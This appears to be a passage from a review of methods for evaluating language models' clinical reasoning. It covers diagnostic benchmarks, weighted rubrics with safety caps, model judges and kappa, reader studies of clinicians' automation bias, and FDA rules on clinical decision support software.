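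ER-Reason also tests whether models can give the final diagnosis without a list of candidates. The best model gave the exact diagnosis code for 39.9% of emergency visits and the correct category, out of 530 broader ones, for 45.1%. Two doctors can easily code the same illness differently, so some of the exact-code misses are excusable, but fewer of the category misses are.

TIMER-Eval tests whether a model can combine entries from different times, keep them in order and recognise trends. It also controls which parts of the record its questions cover. In MedAlign, an earlier benchmark, 55.3% of the instructions concerned the last quarter of the timeline, so a model could do well by reading mainly the latest notes. Jiang and colleagues point out that TIMER-Eval doesn't test whether a model accounts for later entries that cancel earlier ones. Suppose an allergy clinic tests a patient and removes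 the penicillin allergy from her record. A model could list the allergy and its removal in the right order and still advise against penicillin.

Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from real hospital data because exam questions leave out much of what a clinician has to consider, and because scores for open-ended answers can vary with the judge. Even advanced models showed a pronounced gap between their exam results and their accuracy on hospital decisions. Alaa and colleagues found the same when they compared exam questions with matching patients. MR-Bench scores decisions, so a good result would not show that the reasoning behind them was sound.

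### Keeping doubt and noticing a changed fact

A summary can contain all the right findings and still misstate how sure the doctor was. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) extracted 9,184 statements from 1,200 clinical documents and sorted them into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and mentioned only as something to check. Three models then summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients.

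The models tested were gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of which was a leading model even when the study appeared. Without special instructions, they dropped about half or more of the conditions. They preserved the original level of certainty for only 34–46% of the conditions they kept, and stated about two in five as certain, for example by changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". Instructing the models to preserve doubt raised the share that kept the original level of certainty to 56–63% in summaries.

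The true rates are probably less alarming. A program assigned the original labels, and two reviewers who checked a sample found 82% correct. More than a third of the statements were findings the doctor had ruled out. If two in five of those had really become assertions, the models would often have changed "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a much worse fault than the one Du and colleagues describe. It seems more likely that the scoring sometimes missed a "no" or a "perhaps" in a reworded sentence. A hospital that borrows the five levels should have a clinician read some of the apparent failures.

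MamaBench tests whether a model notices the facts that change a diagnosis. Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, describe 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health, all written by a three-member medical team. The second case in each pair changes as few details as possible, such as a risk factor or the timing of a symptom, but has a different correct diagnosis. The main score is the Bias Trap Rate:

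Bias Trap Rate = pairs with only the first case right / all pairs with the first case right

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the first case right in 178 of the 217 pairs, but missed the second case in 46 of those 178 (25.8%). It got both right in 132 pairs (60.8% of the total). GPT-5.4 missed the second case at a similar rate after getting the first right (25.6%), and got both right in 57.6% of pairs. A retrieval method that searches separately for details the first search missed lowered Claude's miss rate on the second case to 20.3%.

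Adewuyi and colleagues interpret these failures as fixation, where the model keeps its first diagnosis even though the facts have changed. However, the formula counts any wrong answer to the second case, including a new one. Their counts for GPT-4o suggest that the second cases are simply hard. With the new retrieval method, GPT-4o missed 60 of the 167 second cases after getting the first case right (35.9%), and 18 of the 50 after getting the first case wrong (36.0%). Fixation should have made the first figure higher. The share of pairs with both cases right is a more useful score, because a model can't raise it by giving the same diagnosis twice.

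The table lists what an assessor can learn from each instrument and what they still have to test another way. None of the instruments shows whether the model's stated reasons produced its answer. Testing that requires experiments such as causal ablation.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Revised-IDEA | How well a note sets out the problem, the differential and the reasons | Changes over time |
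| Script concordance test | Direction and size of a change in belief | Reasoning in free text |
| HealthBench | Quality and safety of answers in health conversations | Soundness of the steps behind a good answer |
| MedR-Bench | Truth, relevance and completeness of written steps | Long records with conflicting entries |
| MedThink-Bench | Share of the experts' points that a response covers | False statements added to those points |
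| ER-Reason | Revision of a differential as evidence arrives | Finding the candidates, which the stepwise test supplies |
| TIMER-Eval | Order and trends across a long record | Whether a later entry cancels an earlier one |
| MR-Bench | Decisions based on hospital data | The reasoning behind those decisions |
| Du and colleagues | Whether rewritten text keeps the source's doubt | Whether the doubt was justified |
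| MamaBench | Whether the diagnosis changes when key facts change | Other specialties and long records |

### Weights and safety caps

Suppose a rubric for treatment advice has ten criteria. Nine of them, such as clear layout and a follow-up date, have a weight of 1. The tenth, that the advice takes account of the patient's penicillin allergy, has a weight of 5. An answer that meets only the first nine scores 9/10, or 90%, if every criterion counts equally. If the criteria are weighted, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, which is 9/14, or 64%.

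The weighted score still doesn't distinguish a dangerous answer from a safer one. A second answer might take account of the allergy but meet only four of the nine minor criteria. It is safer than the first, but its weighted score is (5 + 4)/14, which is also 64%. A safety cap separates the two by failing any answer that misses a critical criterion, however many others it meets. Under this rule, the first answer fails because it misses the allergy, and the second loses marks only for the five minor criteria it doesn't meet.

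In a study by Ismail and colleagues, clinicians wrote five difficult cases with 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). One critical criterion concerned a patient with heart failure whose level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, had fallen from 1240 to 680. No model recognised this fall as evidence against continuing fluid overload, as the criterion required. Overall weighted scores were 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, 38% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

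| Weight | Number of criteria | Share met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0–90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3–45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8–38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4–41.7% |

The models did best on the trivial criteria, but this difference depends on only ten items, and they met critical criteria about as often as those with weights of 3 and 4. The table therefore supports a weaker conclusion than that of Ismail and colleagues, who call the result an inversion of clinical priority. The scores were low partly because the researchers kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%.

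The three leading models all missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria, but 33 of those belong to one case, a woman with severe asthma who is pregnant with twins and has pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The share is still high in the other four cases, where all three models missed 22 of 70 criteria (31%).

The pre-eclampsia case also shows that clinicians can disagree about a critical criterion. All three models failed one because they ruled out the blood pressure drug labetalol due to the patient's asthma, while the experts wanted them to weigh the risk against the benefit. The drug's American label lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication, so a cautious doctor might have failed too. With a safety cap, one such dispute can decide the whole result, so at least two clinicians should agree on each critical criterion before anyone tests a model.

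### Model judges

A hospital that wants to retest a model after every update can't ask clinicians to score every answer each time. In the MedThink-Bench study, expert scoring took about 62 hours, while GPT-4o-mini did the same work in 52 minutes for 80 cents.

The judge needs the experts' reasoning to compare the answer with. When GPT-4o-mini had that reasoning, its scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with human scores, depending on the model under test. Without it, the correlation was at most 0.27, and all twelve models scored between 0.82 and 0.91. Very small judges gave scores that were too high even with the experts' reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had ten judges score the same responses from Llama-3.3-70B. The seven larger judges gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models gave averages of 0.70 to 0.89.

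Judges also do better with yes-or-no questions than with a scale. "Does the answer mention the allergy?" depends less on the judge's opinion than "Rate the safety of this answer from 1 to 5." According to *AutoChecklist* (2026), such questions also avoid the bias of judges that prefer whichever of two answers comes first. In the CheckEval study of 2025, replacing scales with yes-or-no questions raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45. Jiang and colleagues describe this as raw agreement. If it is, part of the gain is due to chance, because two judges who answer at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question and only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

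Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two judges score 100 criteria, each marks 90 as met, and they agree on 86. If each had marked 90% as met at random, both would have said "met" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the criteria and "missed" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance.

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

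Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, which is poor. Both judges marked 83 criteria as met and 3 as missed, and they disagreed on the other 14. Kappa is low because each judge marked ten criteria as missed but they agreed on only three of them, and missed criteria are what a hospital most needs to know about.

High raw agreement can also remain high after correcting for chance. Ismail and colleagues used the three models they were testing as judges too, and these agreed with the experts on 92.8–94.6% of the criteria. The paper doesn't report kappa, but the models met only 38% of the criteria, which puts chance agreement at about 53% and kappa at an estimated 0.85 to 0.89. The method may have raised agreement, because whenever at least two judges disagreed with an expert, the expert looked at the criterion again and could change the verdict.

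Outside medicine, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where a judge chooses between two chatbot answers, the judges matched people's choices 79–85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap of 34–41 points to chance agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because with three possible verdicts (first, second or tie) and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably arises because the agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties. On RewardBench, where one of the two answers is always the right choice, the average gap was about 10 points.

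Norman and colleagues warn that a judge model can be very consistent and still be wrong in the same way each time. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time it repeated the task, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it strongly favored one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. The team recommends reporting kappa, swapping the order of answers, repeating the test at least three times and using more than one kind of benchmark.

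A medical judge also needs to be compared with clinicians, who don't always agree with one another. Ismail and colleagues cite MedHELM, a large set of medical tasks, in which a panel of model judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, and clinicians had 0.43 with one another. Low agreement between a judge and clinicians may therefore mean that the criteria are vague. Some comparisons can use existing labels. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, reuses HealthBench's physician labels to calibrate a judge for maternal health questions. This mamabench is separate from the benchmark called MamaBench.

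### A small test set for emergency diagnosis

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read the notes from a patient's first assessment in the emergency department and suggest a differential diagnosis. None of the published benchmarks fits this use exactly, but the hospital can borrow their designs and apply them to its own records. A workable first set might contain:

- 100 past cases, with each record cut off at the point where the doctor would consult the model. Clinicians write about ten yes-or-no criteria per case and mark as critical any dangerous disease that the list must include.
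- 30 pairs of cases that differ in one or two decisive facts, as in MamaBench. The hospital also reruns the unchanged cases to see how often the answer varies by chance.
- 20 records in which a later entry cancels an earlier one, such as a withdrawn allergy or a corrected blood result.
- 20 records with doubtful findings, such as "possible early pneumonia", to see whether the model treats them as established.

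Clinicians writing a rubric can check it for important gaps against the draft framework in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026). The framework covers seven areas: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, timing, uncertainty, safety and communication. Raters score each area from 1 to 5 and flag safety-critical errors separately. The list of areas is more useful than the scoring, because nobody has yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

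The hospital needs to report false findings separately from missing ones. If the two are combined, a long answer that mentions every dangerous disease but includes two made-up symptoms could score higher than a short, accurate one. The hospital should also report the four parts of the test separately, because a model that ignores corrected results could still have a good average.

Before a model judge takes over the scoring, two clinicians should independently score the same 50 answers. The hospital should then calculate kappa between the two clinicians, and between the judge and the clinicians' agreed verdicts. If the model being evaluated rarely misses a critical criterion, 50 answers may contain too few misses to test the judge. The hospital can add answers from which a clinician has deleted the mention of a dangerous disease and count how many deletions the judge catches. Clinicians should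 still read every answer that the judge marks as failing a critical criterion, along with a sample of those it passes.

The pass mark must be set before anyone sees the results. If the clinicians later change a criterion, they should rescore every answer and measure agreement again on new ones, as Jiang and colleagues advise. Even if the model misses no critical disease in 100 cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. The hospital should keep the cases private, because a developer that trained on them could raise the score without improving the model.

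## Testing whether clinicians can find the errors

A model that passes its tests will still give some wrong answers, and the hospital relies on clinicians to catch them. Clinicians may miss these errors for reasons that the model's score doesn't measure, such as a full waiting room or too much trust in a model that is usually right. To find out how many errors they miss, the hospital has to give them the model's advice on a set of cases, including some where the advice is wrong.

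### Testing the doctor and the model together

Radiologists call this kind of experiment a reader study. Clinicians work through cases with known answers, and the advice contains errors on some of them, either the model's own or ones that the researchers planted. The researchers randomly assign clinicians to get no advice, an answer alone, or an answer with some form of explanation. They then measure three things:

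- how often clinicians follow wrong advice
- how often they reject right advice
- how long they take

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, leads clinicians to follow more of the model's wrong advice. Too little trust leads them to reject more of its right advice, which can affect more patients. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians follow 30% of its wrong advice and reject 8% of its right advice. They follow wrong advice for 30 patients and reject right advice for 72. Some of these patients would have received the wrong diagnosis anyway, so the study also needs a group of clinicians working without the model.

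In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products are wrong far less often than this simulated one, so hospitals can't use the drop to estimate how much harm to expect.

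Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the program failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the program and 39% with it, so a missing prompt can mislead readers too.

The other kind of failure is a likely explanation for the results of the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians worked through up to six difficult cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good advice or asked poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which. Nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used it at most once before.

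### Four ways of presenting the same help

Neither experiment compared different kinds of explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 output in a study of 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group had no help. A second received GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, a third received a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a fourth received one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

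The ranges in this table show how the figures differ depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was right. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on the list.

| Help | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no help | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |
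| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |

Only the step-by-step gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written steps help radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The comparison with the ranked list fits that conclusion, but the comparison with the bare answer doesn't, because radiologists who saw only the answer followed wrong answers about as rarely as those who saw the steps.

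The ranked list may have done badly because readers assumed its five diseases were a complete set and stopped thinking of others. A model's list of the dangerous diseases it has considered could cause the same problem. A list that gives the findings against each disease might work better than a ranking, but a hospital would have to test it.

Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only an answer. That one extra right answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. But the advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right.

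It disappeared in a stricter comparison of cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the answer only and 77.6% with no help. These percentages are consistent with a total of only eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right on all eight, because the ranked-list group followed most wrong advice and would be unlikely to score 95.8% if any of the advice had been wrong. The stricter comparison therefore suggests that format matters little when the advice is right, but it provides almost no evidence about how well radiologists catch errors.

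Another adjustment, for decision time and text length, reduced the gain over no help from 12.2 points to 4.6. This adjustment may be too severe, because if written steps work by making radiologists look longer, adjusting for time removes some of the real benefit.

Radiologists accepted correct step-by-step diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the explanation was right and 94.0% of the time when it was wrong. They either missed the faulty explanations or didn't consider them a reason to change the diagnosis. The invented AFP result in the teratoma case, which came with a correct diagnosis, might well have ended up in the patient's notes.

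GPT-4 alone, which diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly, also did better than every group of radiologists. The step-by-step group accepted at least 90.8% of its correct advice, so the radiologists averaged about 14.5 correct diagnoses on those 16 cases. Because they scored below 16 overall, they must have averaged fewer than 1.5 correct diagnoses on the other four cases, even though they rejected GPT-4's wrong answer on nearly three of them. Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis therefore often replaced it with another wrong one.

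Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4. Clinicians who rarely see an error may look less carefully, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot, so a hospital shouldn't expect the 30.4% figure to hold for a newer model.

### Planted errors and warning lights

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether errors in a model's recommendations mislead physicians who have been trained to use AI. The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70%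 of participants in each group chose to consult the model.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top-choice diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If the reasoning score averages all six cases and the harm fell only on the three with errors, physicians given partly wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on those three.

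As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps, only that these physicians were still vulnerable afterwards. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't establish whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial of a possible remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also received a nudge, which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, to set expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three models from different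 families.

The physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, but the trial doesn't show which part of the nudge produced it. The traffic light reminds physicians to pay attention, but it also shows them the opinion of three other models, so it is in effect a verifier. Physicians may have scored higher because they followed the light rather than because they read more carefully.

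If so, the nudge will work only as well as the models behind it. An error they share with ChatGPT would get a green light, and physicians might trust the wrong advice more than they would without the nudge. A hospital that wants to use such a light should test it on errors its model makes on its own, and count separately what clinicians do when a wrong answer gets a green light.

### A voice assistant in live consultations

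In these trials the case was already written down, whereas in a real consultation the doctor has to draw out the findings while the advice keeps changing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to a real consultation by having 13 Spanish family doctors question a simulated patient that answered aloud. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

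Each doctor held 20 consultations, randomly assigned to be with or without the assistant, and submitted up to three diagnoses after each. After adjustment, these included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, which probably made the gain larger than it would be in a clinic. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer.

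The most useful part of the study is how it measured overreliance. The assistant ran in every consultation but was hidden from doctors in some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40.4%), so much of the agreement came from doctors and software making the same mistake independently.

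After adjustment, the difference was 17.0 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which is compatible with both no overreliance and a great deal of it. Spitzer and colleagues didn't subtract the mistakes that radiologists would have made anyway, so some of their 30.4% is probably coincidence too.

The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points, and to do slight harm on the easiest quarter, where it fell by 7.7. Some of this pattern must be an artefact. The researchers rated a case as hard if the unassisted doctors had got it wrong, and each case had an average of only about three unassisted consultations. If those doctors did badly by chance, an ordinary case would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would appear to do much better on it. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

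### Ways of displaying the reasoning

A hospital can also change how the reasoning looks on the screen. Researchers have tested this mostly on non-clinicians and with non-medical questions, and the two most relevant studies reached opposite conclusions about plain text.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 undergraduates solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format: plain text, interactive text, interactive pseudo-code or an interactive graph, in which arrows connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it. Students correctly judged whether a solution was right 85.6% of the time with the graph and 73.5% of the time with plain text. They took 57.9 seconds per problem with the graph and 64.7 seconds with plain text, a difference that was not statistically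 significant.

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the accuracy with any format. Finding the faulty step is a better test because guessing doesn't help much. Students found it 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text, so the graph does seem to help.

The graph itself may not be the cause, because all three interactive formats also displayed a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour, and the differences in accuracy between the three weren't significant. A hospital could do the equivalent by placing the relevant entries from the patient's record beside each step, without building an evidence graph.

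Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for reasoning, which GPT-5 wrote under different instructions. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, looked for planted errors in answers to questions on maths, logic and general knowledge. This table covers four of the formats.

| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Participants who preferred it |
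|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps did best, but these percentages come from small counts. Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study. The false-alarm rates probably come from two false alarms for plain steps and five for subproblems, and chance could easily produce that difference.

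Lim and colleagues also tested the formats on different errors. For the general-knowledge questions, they planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so that part of the study did not test plain steps on a false fact. This matters because medical errors are often false facts. The traces were also short, averaging about four steps, and a graph may be more useful for a long argument.

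More participants chose the subproblem format than any other as the best for locating errors, yet it had the highest rate of false alarms. A hospital that asks its clinicians which display they prefer still needs to count errors separately.

Some errors are hard to see in any layout. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers a model's moral judgment of a scene and the model's reasoning. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a planted contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of sound explanations, so a missing step raised the reporting rate by only about 24 percentage points. People were less likely to notice errors when the wording was confident or when they agreed with the judgment.

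Park and colleagues found that models given the same task were also poor at detecting missing steps. The trained verifier that Wu and colleagues tested on medical reasoning had the same weakness. Clinicians therefore can't be relied on to catch the omissions that a verifier misses.

### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a single measure of whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this error verifiability. A reader first judges an answer without its explanation, and a reader then judges it with the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, and the score is the average share of correct verdicts, given the explanation, across the four:

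Error verifiability = ¼ (A + B + C + D)

- A: wrong answers that the reader accepted without the explanation
- B: wrong answers that the reader rejected without it
- C: right answers that the reader rejected without it
- D: right answers that the reader accepted without it

Suppose readers with the explanation judge 40% of group A correctly, 70% of group B, 80% of group C and 98% of group D. Their score is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.98) / 4, or 0.72. A reader who accepts everything scores 0 on the first two groups and 1 on the others, which averages to 0.5. If the model is right 90% of the time, that reader has an ordinary accuracy of 90% despite catching no errors.

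Zhu and colleagues used models as the readers in most of their experiments. To check this choice, they had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition maths problems with and without explanations. The explanations didn't help the students, who were right 80.9% of the time with them and 83.6% without. The models agreed with the students only moderately (kappa of about 0.5).

Among the seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training makes wrong answers more convincing. Another possible reason is that more accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, where any reader would struggle to see the mistake.

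Rewriting explanations in a simpler or more structured style had no consistent effect on the verifiability score, but adding outside information raised it. The score rose by 0.026 to 0.086 when a stronger model checked each factual claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text. The traffic light in the nudge trial also added information from other models, so a hospital may gain more by showing clinicians the results of its checks than by rewriting the explanations.

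Nobody has yet established how well the measure works in medicine, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question to future work. A hospital could calculate the measure with its own clinicians as readers, but it should also publish the four parts, because the formula gives the same weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Those mistakes have very different consequences when the diagnosis in question is a torn aorta.

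### A reader study before deployment

A hospital running its own study should recruit the people who will use the model, including junior doctors and night-shift staff. Participants should work from complete patient records in the time they normally have. Short written cases make errors too easy to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

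Each clinician should read some cases with the model and different cases without it, so that nobody sees the same patient twice. Across the group, each case should be read in both conditions. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after receiving a model's help, on the same day, so any improvement could be partly due to a second look at the case.

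The cases with the model should be split again, with clinicians seeing only the answer in some and the answer with the planned explanation in others, to test whether the explanation is worth the time it takes to read. The hospital should also score the model alone on the same cases. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also tends to be better than the two together. If the model alone also does better than clinicians using it in the hospital's study, the hospital should find out which correct advice the clinicians rejected before assuming that their review makes patients safer.

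Most errors in the test should be ones that the hospital's model made on its own. Researchers can then plant others that the model makes too rarely to test otherwise. This table gives some examples.

| Model's output | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis with fluent reasoning | Heart attack, when the patient has a torn aorta | Reject the diagnosis and give the right one |
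| Right diagnosis with an invented finding | A blood result that the laboratory never reported | Accept the diagnosis and strike out the result |
| Missing safety check | A contrast scan with no recent kidney test | Ask for the test or record why the scan can't wait |
| Outdated fact | An allergy that a specialist has since ruled out | Correct the fact and reconsider the treatment |
| No error | Sound advice on an equally hard case | Accept it |

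Clinicians should give a diagnosis and mark any statement they think is wrong. Otherwise, the study can't detect a clinician who accepts the invented result along with the right diagnosis. The sound cases are just as necessary, because without them a clinician who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

Including more wrong advice in the test gives a more precise estimate of how often clinicians follow it, but also gives them more reason to be suspicious than they would have at work. Suppose 20 clinicians each read 40 cases, half of them with the model, which gives 400 assisted readings. If the advice is wrong in 10% of those readings and clinicians follow it in 12 of the 40, the estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. If the advice is wrong in 30% of the readings and clinicians follow it equally often, the range narrows to about 23% to 39%.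 Both ranges should be somewhat wider because the same clinicians and cases recur. Starting with a run of correct advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, makes the test more realistic.

The hospital also has to decide when the advice appears. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Sánchez would rather have the clinician form a view first and then treat the model's output as one more piece of evidence. Early advice probably influences the clinician more, whether it is right or wrong, so the better order depends on how often the model is wrong. A hospital with enough clinicians could also randomise the order.

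For wrong advice, the main result is how often clinicians followed it minus how often unaided clinicians made the same mistake. The hospital should report this separately for each type of error, along with the rejection of right advice, false alarms, overall accuracy and time per case. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the model's own task often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. A short interview after the session can help show this, for example if doctors ignored the model's diagnosis but used its summary of earlier blood tests.

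Before the study begins, the hospital should set a limit on how many errors of each type clinicians can miss, with the strictest limits for errors that could kill a patient. If clinicians miss too many invented results, linking every result to its laboratory entry may be enough. If they too often fail to notice that a safety check is missing, a program should do that check. The hospital should then repeat the study with new cases, because clinicians who have seen the first set know what to look for.

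## Meeting legal requirements and running the system in a hospital

Even if clinicians catch most of a model's errors, a hospital may not be free to use it, because the law may treat the software as a medical device. In the United States, this depends partly on whether a health professional can "independently review the basis" of the software's recommendations, a condition Congress set in 2016 when it exempted some software from device regulation.

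### The American exemption

The exemption is part of the 21st Century Cures Act and covers certain clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates American medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the full text. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

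1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

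A model that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion however well its output is explained, but one that reads the radiologist's written report can meet it. Similarly, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. A hospital assistant that works from notes and laboratory results could therefore lose its exemption if the developer adds analysis of the scans.

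The January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that required software to offer more than one option to avoid enforcement, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of FDA's examples is a program that normally lists several possible diagnoses but gives only one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

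Developers no longer have to pad a list with unlikely options, which is an improvement. But a model that settles on a diagnosis too early will present a single option when it should have presented several, so the developer needs evidence that the alternatives are improbable when the model presents only one. Under the guidance, FDA is only choosing not to enforce the rules for single-recommendation software, and it could change that policy without a new law. Cooley goes further than the guidance in describing such software as potentially outside the device definition.

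Software for urgent decisions remains outside the exemption. FDA used to discuss it mainly under the third criterion and now discusses it mainly under the fourth, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA's overall approach hasn't changed and that it still hasn't defined "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

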